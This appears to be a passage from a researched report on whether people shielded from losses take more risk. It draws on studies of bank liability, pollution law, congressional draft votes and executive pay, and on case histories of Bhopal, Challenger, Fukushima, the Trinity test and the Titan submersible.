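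The researchers paired neighbouring states within the same Federal Reserve district, because the regional reserve banks handled the crisis very differently, and compared banks of similar size. Nationally regulated banks had double liability everywhere, so their failures showed whether one state had simply suffered a worse slump than its neighbour.

Double liability is also an unusually good test of incentives. If a regulator makes a bank hold more capital, the bank becomes safer even if nobody behaves differently, because it has more money to absorb losses. Under double liability, shareholders paid only after the bank had failed, so their payments could not have saved it. Managers and directors usually owned many shares, so the people who made the decisions stood to lose money under the rule.

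It is less clear what the limited-liability banks did differently. In 1928, before the Depression, they had not borrowed more or held less cash than other banks. Aldunate and colleagues suggest that they may have made riskier loans, or gambled after their first losses. Depositors may also have been quicker to withdraw money from banks they thought were weaker. If so, the 29 per cent partly reflects depositors' fears and overstates how much extra risk the owners chose. The result also depends on counting a bank as failed if another bank bought it. Limited-liability banks were 69 per cent more likely to be bought, but only 20 per cent more likely to close permanently.

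Earlier studies had conflicting results. Richard Grossman, who compared states from 1892 to 1930, found that limited liability was associated with more bank failures in normal times but fewer in crises. Tyler Goodspeed found something close to the reverse in the years before 1863. Banks with limited liability were more likely to fail in the Panic of 1837 but, if anything, slightly less likely to fail in calmer years. Kris Mitchener found no clear relationship in county data from the Depression.

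The newer study deserves more weight than these because it followed individual banks and matched them more closely. But double liability might not always make banks safer. It makes owners more careful, but it may make depositors less careful, because those who expect to recover their money from shareholders have less reason to check what the bank is doing. The balance between these effects could vary from one period to another.

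### Parent companies and polluted ground

Large companies often own their factories through subsidiaries. If a subsidiary goes bankrupt before cleaning up its land, the parent company usually does not have to pay for the cleanup. The 1980 US Superfund law makes the owners and operators of toxic sites pay for cleanup, which costs $43 million on average, but it did not say when a parent company counted as an operator. Courts covering about half of the country's plants held parents liable if they controlled the subsidiary, or in some regions if they could have controlled it. Other courts almost never held parents liable.

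The Supreme Court ruled in 1998, in *United States v. Bestfoods*, that a parent company counts as an operator only if it runs the polluting plant itself. The ruling gave parent companies in half the country much more protection from liability but changed little for the rest.

Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used this ruling to study toxic waste that plants put into the ground between 1994 and 2003. They could compare plants that had the same parent company but were in different regions. They report that ground pollution rose by 5 to 9 per cent after the ruling at plants whose parents had gained protection, relative to other plants. Releases of chemicals known to harm people rose about as much as releases of other chemicals.

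Several findings suggest that liability was the cause. Plants without a parent company did not pollute more, so a regional boom is an unlikely explanation. The affected plants became 15 to 17 per cent less likely to reduce pollution by changing how they made things, for example by modifying equipment, while their output and employment did not change. The effects were concentrated in subsidiaries less able to pay their debts, which fits Shavell's theory of judgment-proof companies.

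But the size of the increase is in serious doubt because of how the researchers measured it. Nearly 85 per cent of their records showed no ground pollution. Since zero has no logarithm, they added one pound to every figure before taking logarithms. On this scale, a plant going from zero to one pound of waste counts as much as a plant going from 10,000 pounds to 20,000. The 5 to 9 per cent is also a percentage of the average logarithm, so it does not mean that plants released 5 to 9 per cent more waste.

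Cohn, Liu and Wardlaw (2022), in *Count (and count-like) data in finance*, showed that this common method can get the direction of an effect wrong. They reanalysed the simplest version of the Bestfoods comparison with a Poisson model, which estimates the change in the pounds themselves. The best estimate became a fall of about 5 per cent, but the true change could plausibly have been anything from a fall of a quarter to a rise of a quarter.

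This does not refute the original finding. A Poisson model gives the largest polluters much more influence, and it may not be the best choice for data with so many zeros. Akey and Appel got similar results when they added 1,000 pounds instead of one, which makes tiny releases matter much less. The finding that prevention dropped is more secure, because it depends on whether a plant took a step to reduce pollution and involves no logarithms. Plants probably became less careful, but it is unclear how much extra waste went into the ground.

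Research on accidents also suggests that people take more risk when others bear the loss. Anna Alberini and David Austin found in 2002 that strict liability was associated with fewer environmental accidents. However, Roy Shapira and Luigi Zingales have argued that companies can be well aware of their legal liability and still find it worthwhile to pollute.

### Pollution just upstream of a border

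River pollution is another test, because a town with a factory near its downstream border can keep the jobs and taxes while its neighbour gets the dirty water. Hilary Sigman found in 2002 that rivers outside the European Union carried more of one common type of pollution just before crossing an international border than elsewhere.

Cities and factories might be near borders for other reasons, so Molly Lipscomb and Ahmed Mobarak (2017) studied Brazil, which has often redrawn its county boundaries. The same stretch of river could be well inside a county one year and next to its border a few years later. They estimated that pollution rose by 2.3 per cent for each kilometre a river flowed towards the county's downstream border. In China, Hongbin Cai, Yuyu Chen and Qing Gong (2016) found up to 20 per cent more water-polluting activity in the most downstream county of a province than in similar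 counties elsewhere.

These studies are good evidence that officials tolerate more harm when it falls on outsiders, but weaker evidence about how they treat risk. An official who approves a polluting factory beside the border knows that the neighbours will get dirty water, whereas an official who approves a dangerous factory can hope that nothing will happen.

### Legislators with sons of draft age

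The best study of this question in politics is *No Kin In The Game* (McGuirk, Hilger and Miller, 2017), which examined votes on conscription in the US Congress between 1917 and 1974, a period that included both world wars and the wars in Korea and Vietnam. They identified the families of 2,287 legislators and compared legislators who had sons of draft age with those who had daughters of the same age. McGuirk told Tufts Now (2024) that a child's sex is effectively random, so it is unlikely to be related to a legislator's background or ideology.

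On average, legislators voted for conscription 58 per cent of the time. Those with draft-age sons were 7 to 11 percentage points less likely to do so than those with daughters. Having a draft-age son made no difference to their votes on military questions unrelated to the draft.

The study also helps separate ignorance from indifference, which Diamond's examples rarely do. Legislators were 12.7 points more likely to support conscription a year after their youngest son passed the age limit for the draft than a year before. If legislators with sons had voted differently only because they had learned more about what war does to families, their votes should not have changed at that point, because they would not have forgotten what they knew. For these legislators, the personal stake seems to have mattered more than the information.

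However, the study does not show whether legislators with daughters cared too little about other people's sons or legislators with sons cared too much about their own. A legislator who weighed everyone's losses equally would not obviously have voted against conscription during the Second World War. In the First World War, when the draft was popular, legislators with draft-age sons were less likely to win re-election.

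One vote among hundreds rarely decides a law, so a legislator could do little to protect a son by voting against the draft. Legislators with sons may have voted more out of fear than calculation. A leader who could decide alone would have a stronger reason to act on a personal stake, so the effect might be larger for presidents and company founders than for members of Congress.

### Bank chiefs who lost fortunes

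In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz (2011) found no evidence that banks did better in the 2008 financial crisis when their chief executives' interests were more closely aligned with those of shareholders. On some measures, these banks did worse. If people are more careful when they have a lot to lose, these banks should have done better. The chief executives in the study had not sold their shares in anticipation of the crisis, and lost about $30 million each on average.

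This seriously challenges the simple view that people are cautious when they have a personal stake. One explanation is that the bankers did not see the crisis coming. A personal stake gives people a reason to look for danger, but they may still miss it.

Another explanation is that owning bank shares can encourage risk-taking, because shareholders' losses are limited. Suppose a bank has $100 million in assets and owes depositors $95 million, leaving shareholders with $5 million. It considers a gamble with an even chance of gaining $10 million or losing $15 million. The gamble loses $2.5 million on average, but shareholders would gain $2.5 million on average, because they would get the full $10 million gain and could lose only their $5 million. A chief executive who owned more shares would have more reason to take the gamble. With double liability, shareholders could have to pay in another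 $5 million, which would reduce their average gain to zero.

Other research supports this explanation. Aldunate and colleagues cite several studies in which tying bankers' interests to shareholders' interests, without exposing the bankers to more of the losses, led to excessive risk-taking and hidden losses. They also cite Sjoerd van Bekkum, who found that bank managers took less risk if they held more of their own bank's debt, which loses value when the bank fails but gains little when its risky bets succeed. The increase in pollution after Bestfoods came mainly from companies whose executive pay rewarded a volatile share price.

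Executives' large losses on paper can also be misleading. Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann calculated that the top executives of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, two investment banks that collapsed in 2008, had received about $1.4 billion and $1 billion respectively from bonuses and share sales since 2000. They lost a great deal in the collapse but could keep the money they had already received.

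### Choosing for a stranger

In the laboratory, researchers can randomly assign people to face a loss or be protected from it. In a typical experiment, volunteers choose between a safe payment and a gamble, some for themselves and others for a stranger.

Evan Polman and Kaiyang Wu (2020) combined 128 results from 71 papers and found that people took slightly more risk when choosing for others, by 0.105 standard deviations. With a difference of that size, a randomly picked person choosing for someone else would take more risk than a randomly picked person choosing for themselves about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no difference. An earlier meta-analysis by Eleonore Batteux, Eamonn Ferguson and Richard Tunney (2019) found no reliable overall difference. Results varied widely in both meta-analyses, so the kind of decision seems to matter more than whether it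 is for someone else.

But in most of these experiments, volunteers who choose for a stranger gain nothing if the gamble pays off, so they have no selfish reason to take it. A mining company that leaves its waste behind, by contrast, keeps the profits from the ore. In *Risking Other People's Money*, Ola Andersson and colleagues offered volunteers bonuses that rewarded taking risks with other people's payments. Volunteers took more risk, with little apparent concern for the people who might lose. The researchers concluded that it does not take a "financial psychopath" to behave this way. A reward for taking risks therefore seems to matter more than distance from the loss.

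Power itself may also make people underestimate danger. Cameron Anderson and Adam Galinsky (2006) reported five studies in which people who had power, or felt powerful, were more optimistic about risks and more willing to take them. If this is right, elites could underweight a danger even when fully exposed to it, because they would expect things to turn out well.

Later studies suggest that power does not always lead people to take more risk. Jon Maner and colleagues found in 2007 that power made some people more cautious, particularly if they wanted power and were at risk of losing it. Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap reported in 2010 that people who held an expansive "power pose" for a couple of minutes became more willing to gamble. When Eva Ranehill and colleagues repeated the experiment with 200 people in 2015, the poses made them feel more powerful but had no effect on how much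 risk they took. This result is stronger evidence against the effect of power poses than against the effect of power itself, because holding a pose is very different from running a company. But it also shows that feeling powerful does not always make people take more risk.

### From ordinary losses to catastrophes

For ordinary losses, being shielded often seems to change behaviour by roughly 10 to 20 per cent. Having a draft-age son reduced support for conscription by 12 to 19 per cent of its average level, and the Bestfoods ruling reduced one kind of pollution prevention by 15 to 17 per cent. Weisburd estimated that each $100 of protection raised accidents among Israeli drivers by about 10 per cent. The increase in bank distress was larger, but depositors may have caused some of it. Jin found no effect of insurance on phone use, and the average effect of choosing for a stranger is close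 to zero. Journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, so the true average may be smaller.

These figures cannot simply be applied to catastrophes, where the effect of being shielded might be much larger. Each study compared people with somewhat different stakes, such as shareholders who could lose $100 and shareholders who could lose $200. A company whose product could kill millions of people might be able to pay for less than a thousandth of the harm, and no experiment has compared such a company with one that would bear all of it.

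The effect of being shielded might also be smaller for rare catastrophes. Bankers see loans go bad every year, and legislators in wartime read casualty lists. Hardly anyone has experienced a catastrophe that happens once in a thousand years, so people who are fully exposed to it may neglect it almost as much as people who are shielded. The bank chiefs of 2008 lost fortunes in that year's crisis, even though similar crises had happened before.

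Researchers would find it very hard to settle this question by counting disasters. Suppose 100 companies that would bear the whole loss each run a dangerous plant for 50 years, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster each year. On average, they would have five disasters in total. If being shielded raised the risk by 29 per cent, as limited liability did for bank distress, another 100 shielded companies would average between six and seven. Chance alone would often produce a bigger gap. Researchers would learn more by comparing companies' precautions, as the Bestfoods study did.

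## Were the people who decided shielded in past technological disasters?

Facing a danger in person has not reliably made decision-makers careful about it. The chief executive behind the Titan submersible dismissed years of warnings about its hull and died aboard in 2023. In 1945, physicists took seriously the possibility that the first atomic test would set fire to the atmosphere and kill everyone, including them. The test went ahead without measurements that two of their leaders had thought necessary.

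Shielded people also took risks that look reckless now. The table compares five cases, including the atomic test, where the catastrophe the physicists feared did not happen.

| Case | Who decided | What they stood to lose | What they had been told | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhopal gas leak, 1984 | Union Carbide in the United States and the managers of its Indian subsidiary | Money and reputation, plus physical danger for managers on the site | Inspectors had warned of a large toxic leak | Ran the plant with safety equipment out of use |
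| Challenger launch, 1986 | Managers at NASA and a rocket manufacturer | Jobs, reputations and a contract | Engineers advised against launching in the cold | Launched |
| Fukushima meltdowns, 2011 | Executives of the power company TEPCO | Jobs, reputations and, in theory, their savings | A tsunami could be far higher than the plant was designed for | Asked for more research |
| First atomic test, 1945 | Army leaders and physicists | Their lives, along with everyone else's | Igniting the atmosphere was extremely unlikely, but nobody had measured the key reaction | Went ahead |
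| Titan submersible, 2023 | The company's chief executive | His life and his company | The hull might fail | Kept diving |

### Bhopal's distant owners

On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. The tank overheated, and about 40 tonnes of poisonous gas drifted over the poor neighbourhoods outside the gates. The Indian authorities eventually counted more than 5,000 deaths, and campaigners put the number several times higher.

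Union Carbide, a chemical company based in Connecticut, owned just over half of the Indian company that ran the Bhopal plant. In 1982, its American engineers inspected the plant and warned that it could release large amounts of toxic material. The Indian managers later reported that they had fixed most of the faults. But by December 1984 they had switched off the tank's refrigeration, and the flare tower for burning off escaping gas was waiting for a repair. The plant was losing money and Union Carbide wanted to sell it, so the owners had few future profits to protect.

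Union Carbide settled with the Indian government over the Bhopal leak in 1989 for $470 million, about a twentieth of its annual sales. India had asked for more than $3 billion. Police arrested the chief executive, Warren Anderson, when he flew to Bhopal after the leak, but he left the country on bail and never returned to stand trial. In 2010, an Indian court convicted seven former managers of the company's Indian subsidiary of causing death by negligence. They received two-year sentences and immediate bail. India's Supreme Court refused in 2023 to reopen the settlement.

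The Bhopal settlement can't have made anyone careless before the 1984 leak, because nobody knew then how small it would be. Union Carbide lost about a quarter of its stock market value in the days after the leak, so investors evidently feared a much larger bill. If being shielded affected the company's decisions, it must have done so through what the owners expected beforehand. They may have assumed that an accident in India would cost them less than one in the United States.

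Union Carbide also made methyl isocyanate, the chemical that leaked at Bhopal, in Institute, West Virginia. That plant leaked small amounts of it 28 times in the five years before Bhopal. In August 1985, a leak of other chemicals there sent more than 100 people to hospital. Having American lawyers and regulators nearby had not made the company careful enough to prevent leaks, although the Institute plant had better monitoring equipment and never had a disaster on Bhopal's scale. Bhopal fits Diamond's claim better than the other four cases do, but the effect of distant owners is hard to separate from that of a failing business.

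### How a warning sign became normal

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets because the cold had stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed the joint.

The evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, advised against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12 degrees Celsius), the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown. NASA managers objected that the evidence was weak. Thiokol's managers then talked privately, and one of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers overruled the engineers. Neither the crew nor the officials who gave final approval heard about the dispute.

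None of the managers who decided to launch the space shuttle Challenger was going to fly on it. After years of research, the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that they had mostly followed the rules. She had expected to find that they had broken rules to keep to a schedule, risking the astronauts' lives.

The boosters' design allowed for no damage to the O-rings. When hot gas eroded one on the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers calculated that a ring could lose more material and still seal the joint, and they classed the damage as an acceptable risk. Later flights came back with worse damage, and each safe return seemed to confirm that the joint could tolerate it. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. By 1986, people at NASA and Thiokol were used to damage that would have alarmed them five years earlier.

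If Vaughan is right, a manager who had to ride in the shuttle might have reasoned in much the same way. Other evidence suggests that managers underestimated the danger. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle as high as about 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000.

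Vaughan's account is less convincing for the final evening. The engineer Roger Boisjoly had warned in a memo six months earlier that the joint could cost lives, and he repeated his objections on the call. Engineers normally had to show that a launch was safe, but this time the managers in effect asked them to prove that it was unsafe. If the managers had been going to fly themselves, they might at least have asked to wait for a warmer day.

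### Two power stations and one tsunami

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and a tsunami about 13 metres high knocked out 12 of its 13 emergency generators. Three reactors overheated and melted down. In May 2026, more than 22,600 people were still living away from their homes, according to *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026), an article in the Chinese news outlet Caixin.

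The Fukushima plant was vulnerable to tsunamis from the start. Synolakis and Kânoğlu (2015) explain in *The Fukushima accident was preventable* that TEPCO built it on a natural bluff, which the company cut from at least 30 metres high down to 10 metres. The lower site made it easier to deliver equipment and pump in seawater, and put the reactors closer to bedrock. TEPCO also put most of the emergency generators in basements.

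In 2002, a government panel concluded that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could happen anywhere along the part of the coast that includes TEPCO's Fukushima plant. In 2008, TEPCO's staff used this conclusion to estimate wave heights of 8.4 to 10.2 metres, while the plant's defences assumed 5.7 metres. Water can climb higher as it runs inland, and JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025) puts the highest predicted level at 15.6 metres.

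TEPCO's executives asked a society of civil engineers to study the question further instead of building new defences. TEPCO says that in December 2008 it also postponed a wider review of earthquake safety because it needed time to respond to a new directive, and that it set no new date for the final report. It told the regulator about the high estimate on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami. A parliamentary commission later concluded that operators and regulators had "prioritized the interests of their organizations over the public's safety", as NEI Magazine reports.

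Masao Yoshida's career suggests that disbelief in the high tsunami estimate was part of the problem. In 2008, he ran the TEPCO department that handled the estimate and took part in the decision to wait. Two years later he became manager of Fukushima Daiichi, and he was there when the tsunami struck. Someone who believed the estimate and was counting on being far away would be unlikely to have taken that job.

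The Tohoku Electric Power Company's Onagawa nuclear plant was closer to the earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi and met a tsunami at least as high, but it shut down safely. When the company was planning the plant in 1968, interviews with local people suggested that tsunamis there reached about 3 metres. Its committee also considered the great tsunamis of 869 and 1611, and chose a site level of 14.8 metres. The earthquake lowered the ground by a metre, which left the site less than a metre above the wave of about 13 metres.

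In *Onagawa*, Meshkati and Ryu (2014) attribute the difference mainly to the two companies' attitudes to safety. They give much of the credit to Yanosuke Hirai, a Tohoku Electric vice-president who insisted on protection against natural disasters. Hirai died in 1986, according to the blog post *Not losing to the rain* (2012). He had little to lose from a tsunami that came 25 years after his death, but neither short tenure nor distance in time seems to have made him careless.

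Geography might explain why Tohoku Electric built higher than TEPCO. Tohoku Electric has its head office in Sendai, on the coast the tsunami devastated, whereas TEPCO's is in Tokyo. Executives who live in a region know its history and may have family there, which would support Diamond's point about distance. Differences in legal protection probably don't explain the choice, because both companies operated under the same nuclear regulations.

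But two plants are too few to show this, and luck also played a part. At the Tokai plant, farther south, builders finished a wall protecting the seawater pumps on 9 March 2011, two days before a 5.4-metre wave arrived. TEPCO's second plant in Fukushima stood at 12 metres, above a wave of about 9 metres. It was damaged, but its operators managed to shut down all four reactors. The same executives were responsible for both Fukushima plants.

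### The cases against TEPCO's executives

After rulings by Japanese courts, the Tepco executives so far have no criminal convictions over the Fukushima disaster and owe no damages. Prosecutors declined to bring charges, but a citizens' panel twice voted to overrule them, and court-appointed lawyers put three former executives on trial for professional negligence. The Tokyo District Court acquitted them in 2019. The High Court upheld the acquittals in 2023, as The Standard's *Tokyo court upholds not guilty verdict for ex Tepco execs over Fukushima disaster* reports.

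Japan's Supreme Court confirmed the acquittals of two of the three former TEPCO executives on 5 March 2025. The third, former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata, had died the previous October. The legal scholar Masahide Maeda (前田, 2025, *東電原発事故刑事上告審決定*) considers the decision a natural application of earlier Japanese case law on negligence. The Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, an anti-nuclear group, disagrees, arguing in its *News Watch* that the trial court failed to hold the executives responsible for delaying measures their own staff had requested.

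Shareholders also sued on TEPCO's behalf. In 2022, the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay the company 13.3 trillion yen, or about $92 billion at the exchange rate in Taipei Times (2025). The High Court overturned the order on 6 June 2025, ruling that the executives could not have foreseen the tsunami. The shareholders have appealed to the Supreme Court, according to USALI's *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima*. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

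Even if the shareholders win, the size of the award would add little deterrence, because the executives, like Shavell's judgment-proof companies, can lose only what they own. They also could not have known in 2008 that they would face such a claim. But they knew that a scandal could end their careers, because TEPCO's chief executive and four other top executives had resigned in 2002 after the company admitted falsifying safety records.

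The company itself had a great deal to lose, because Japanese law made it liable for nuclear damage without limit, but the government kept it in business. TEPCO and the defendants argued in court that the state was paying for most of the compensation and decontamination, which left TEPCO with a bill of around 510 billion yen by early 2021 (Japan Times, *Former Tepco executives ordered to pay ¥13 trillion to company over Fukushima nuclear disaster*, 2022). In November 2026, Japan's Board of Audit estimated that the state would recover its money in fiscal 2050 at the earliest, or 15 years later than that if TEPCO's share price stays where it is (日本時事新聞, *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度 株価が今のままなら15年延びる 検査院*, 2026).

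### Could the first atomic bomb set fire to the air?

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, three years before the first atomic bomb test, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that such a bomb might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. Each fusion would release energy, which might cause more fusions until the whole atmosphere had burned. Hans Bethe, who later led theory at the Los Alamos laboratory, thought this extremely unlikely. "I didn't believe it from the first minute", Nautilus quotes him as saying in 1982.

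Robert Oppenheimer, who would lead the laboratory, took the idea seriously enough to cross the country by train to discuss it with the physicist Arthur Compton. Compton later recalled thinking it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind", according to CounterPunch's *Trinity Bomb Test* (2025). The two men concluded that they needed more experiments to rule out the danger, according to Wiescher and Langanke's *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (2024).

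Bethe's estimates showed that the bomb would not create the temperature or pressure needed to ignite the atmosphere. But by the Trinity test in July 1945, physicists still had not measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they could not call ignition impossible.

Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a secret report the following year. A fire in the air can spread only if fusion produces energy faster than the hot gas loses it. They assumed nitrogen nuclei would fuse fairly easily, and calculated how much energy this would release at each temperature. Fast-moving nuclei pass some of their energy to electrons, which give it off as X-rays. Air is transparent to these rays, so the energy escapes. They divided the rate of loss by the rate of production and called the result a safety factor. This factor stayed above 1 at every temperature, which meant the fire would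 always go out.

But the margin shrank at high temperatures, and the report called further work "highly desirable". The people who ordered the test had relied on theory. In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory built a particle accelerator to measure the reactions. They found that nitrogen was even less likely to fuse than the report had assumed, so the test had been safe.

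In a popular version of the story, Compton accepted a three-in-a-million chance. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* traces the figure to a 1959 article by the writer Pearl Buck, who had interviewed him. Compton said it was the highest risk he would have tolerated, which is hard to reconcile with his earlier claim that he would not have run any risk at all. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to an expected loss of nearly 7,000 lives, even without counting future generations.

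The same test put local people in danger of radioactive fallout, which the decision-makers mostly escaped. Scientists had warned beforehand that dust might force nearby towns to evacuate. The army kept soldiers ready but never gave the order. Officials told the public that an ammunition store had exploded, and residents went on living in the fallout, according to NTI's *Risky Business*. Leading physicists had carefully studied the danger they shared with everyone, while officials did not tell the people of New Mexico about a much more likely danger. This contrast supports Diamond's claim, but a threat to all life deserves more attention than a local one, and wartime secrecy could also explain the silence about fallout.

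### Would a jury have refused?

Luke Kemp thinks a jury of ordinary citizens would "almost certainly" have said no to the test. In Wismayer's magazine profile, *Humanity's Endgame*, he imagines choosing 100 Americans by lottery, giving them impartial expert advice and asking them whether to detonate the bomb. He points out that Germany had already surrendered, and he believes that Japan was close to doing so.

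Nobody has tested this, and the answer would depend heavily on what the experts told the jury. Bethe would have said ignition was out of the question, but another physicist might have said nobody had measured the reaction. Many jurors would also have had relatives fighting in the Pacific. In a Gallup poll in August 1945, 85 per cent of Americans approved of the atomic bombing of Japanese cities. They were answering a different question, after the bombs had gone off without destroying the world, but the result is still a reason to doubt Kemp's confidence.

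A refusal by the jurors would not have shown that the physicists were shielded, because both groups would have died in the same fire. Unlike the physicists, the jurors would not have spent years building the bomb, and their careers would not have depended on it. Kemp's argument is therefore mainly about who should have the power to take such a risk, which fits his view that hierarchies tend to put the wrong people in charge.

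### A chief executive who trusted his submersible

Stockton Rush risked his own life on his decisions. He ran OceanGate, an American company that took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic, and he often piloted its submersible, the Titan. On 18 June 2023, the Titan's hull gave way deep in the Atlantic, killing Rush and the four other people aboard.

Most deep-diving submersibles have metal hulls, but the main part of the Titan's was carbon fibre, which is light and can weaken with repeated dives. In 2018, OceanGate's director of marine operations, David Lochridge, wrote a report on the vessel's safety problems, and the company fired him. The same year, more than three dozen people in the industry signed a letter urging OceanGate's chief executive, Stockton Rush, to have the design independently certified. He refused, and complained that established companies used safety as an excuse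 to block innovation.

The Titan also had sensors that were supposed to detect damage to the hull. People aboard heard a loud bang at the end of a dive in July 2022, and the sensor readings changed afterwards, but Rush kept diving. The US Coast Guard concluded in 2025 that the disaster was preventable and that Rush had been negligent. If he had survived, its investigators would have recommended that prosecutors consider criminal charges.

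When Lochridge challenged him in 2018, Rush said that he had no wish to die and that the dives would be among the safest things he ever did. His willingness to dive himself suggests that he meant it. OceanGate was short of money by early 2023, and he may have felt that stopping would ruin the company. But if he had expected the hull to fail, he would still have had strong reason to stop, because he would lose his life as well as the company.

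Rush is an extreme example of the optimists who end up in charge of dangerous projects. His presence on board may even have made things worse, because passengers could take it as proof that the Titan was safe, when it was only good evidence that he believed it was.

### People who live below the dam

Unlike Rush, the people in the dam story from Diamond's 2003 Edge lecture did not choose their risk. Diamond attributed the lack of concern among those closest to the dam to denial.

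Even if the pattern is real, denial is only one possible cause. People who fear the dam may move away or never settle in the valley, so those who live there would be the least worried. Some residents may work at the dam and know it is well built. Others may have stopped noticing it after decades without an accident, much as NASA got used to damaged O-rings. Researchers could compare newcomers with people who grew up there, or ask the same people before and after they moved. They could also check who takes part in evacuation drills, since people may deny being afraid and still prepare.

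People may find it easier to admit a danger when they have some control over it, which might explain why exposure had the opposite effect in Diamond's Dutch example. The Dutch can pay for higher dikes and vote for people who will maintain them, while a family living below someone else's dam can do little except leave.

### What a list of disasters leaves out

A list of famous disasters can mislead in the same way as Diamond's list of famous collapses. Suppose 900 of 1,000 hazardous plants have distant owners. If distance makes no difference and ten plants have disasters, about nine of the ten will still have distant owners. Ignored warnings can mislead for a similar reason. Large organisations act on only some of the many warnings they receive, but investigators search the files mainly after something has gone wrong.

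A disaster can also make each of its causes seem more powerful than it was. At Fukushima, TEPCO lowered the site, put generators in basements and shelved a high tsunami estimate, and the regulator failed to intervene. The accident might not have happened if any one of these had been different, so each looks decisive in hindsight. Yet the plant had operated on its lowered site for 40 years before the accident. Similarly, the shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger was lost, and the Titan had reached the Titanic about a dozen times before it imploded.

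The people discussing the Challenger launch made a similar mistake by looking only at the temperatures of earlier flights that had O-ring damage. Damage had occurred on both cold and warm days, so temperature didn't seem to matter much. When the presidential commission later included the flights without damage, it found that O-rings had been damaged on all four flights with a joint temperature of 63 degrees Fahrenheit or colder, but on only three of the 20 warmer flights.

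To learn whether shielded people take more risk, researchers also need cases that did not end in disaster. ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data for 2 nuclear reactors* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the president and chairperson of Chubu Electric, a Japanese power company, said they would resign over manipulated earthquake data for two nuclear reactors. No accident had exposed the manipulation, so a study based only on disasters would miss it.

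## Which ways of holding decision-makers to account have reduced risk?

Tanker spills in American waters became much rarer after a 1990 law made shipowners pay more for them, and the law probably caused part of the decline. Confidential reporting by pilots and mutual inspection of nuclear plants probably helped too, although nobody has compared similar airlines or plants with and without them. British bankers say personal liability has made them more cautious, but there is no good evidence that it has reduced losses. Sharing the danger did not lead the Dutch to strengthen their dikes before the flood of 1953. American voters give presidents little reason to prepare for disasters.

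| Mechanism | What changed for decision-makers | What happened | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for oil spills, US, 1990 | Much larger bills after a spill | Far fewer large spills | Stricter inspections and a worldwide decline |
| Personal liability for bankers, UK, 2016 | Regulators could punish them for failures in their area | Managers reported more caution | Other banking reforms |
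| Shared nuclear insurance, US | Owners would pay for one another's accidents | No accident has triggered the shared payments | Severe accidents are rare |
| Nuclear licensing, US | They needed permission to operate | Few serious accidents, but some long-neglected faults | No unlicensed plants to compare |
| Mutual nuclear inspection, US, 1979 | Rivals could see their mistakes | Better-run plants | Tougher federal inspection |
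| Confidential reporting by pilots, US, 1976 | Less punishment for admitting a mistake | More than a million reports, and fewer crashes | Better aircraft and cockpit alarms |
| Dutch water boards | They lived behind the dikes they managed | 1,836 deaths in 1953 | War damage and lack of money |
| US presidential elections | Votes for disaster relief, none for preparation | Little spending on preparation | Voters may not know that preparation pays |

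### Bigger bills for oil spills

In March 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. The cleanup cost about $2 billion and the damage to natural resources came to another $1 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oil Spills* (2023). Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which made a tanker's owner liable for up to $10 million or $1,200 per gross ton, whichever was greater, and removed the limit in cases of gross negligence. The owner of a 100,000-ton tanker could owe $120 million for an ordinary accident. The Act also required tankers to have double hulls, phased in between 1995 and 2015.

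Homan and Steiner (2008), in *OPA 90's impact at reducing oil spills*, modelled the number of spills in American waters each year from 1976 to 2004, allowing for the amount of oil shipped, its price, and the number and size of tankers. After 1990, there were about 63 per cent fewer spills of more than 10,000 gallons than these factors would predict, before counting the benefit of double hulls. That figure includes the effects of everything else that changed in 1991, such as better inspections, so it does not measure the effect of liability alone.

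Spills had also been falling worldwide before the Act. ITOPF, which advises shipowners on spills, reports in *Oil Tanker Spill Statistics 2025* (2026) that spills of more than 700 tonnes averaged 24.5 a year in the 1970s and 9.4 in the 1980s. Homan and Steiner compared spills in American waters only with earlier spills there, so their 63 per cent may include part of this worldwide decline.

But the worldwide decline was slow in the years that matter most. Between the 1980s and the 1990s, the number of spills of at least seven tonnes fell by about a fifth, and the total volume barely changed. The improvement in American waters was much more abrupt. The National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998) counted 18 spills of more than a million gallons from tankers and barges between 1973 and 1990, and none between 1991 and 1995. At the earlier rate of one a year, the chance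 of five years without such a spill would be less than 1 per cent. The underlying rate may already have fallen by 1990, but something probably changed in American waters in particular.

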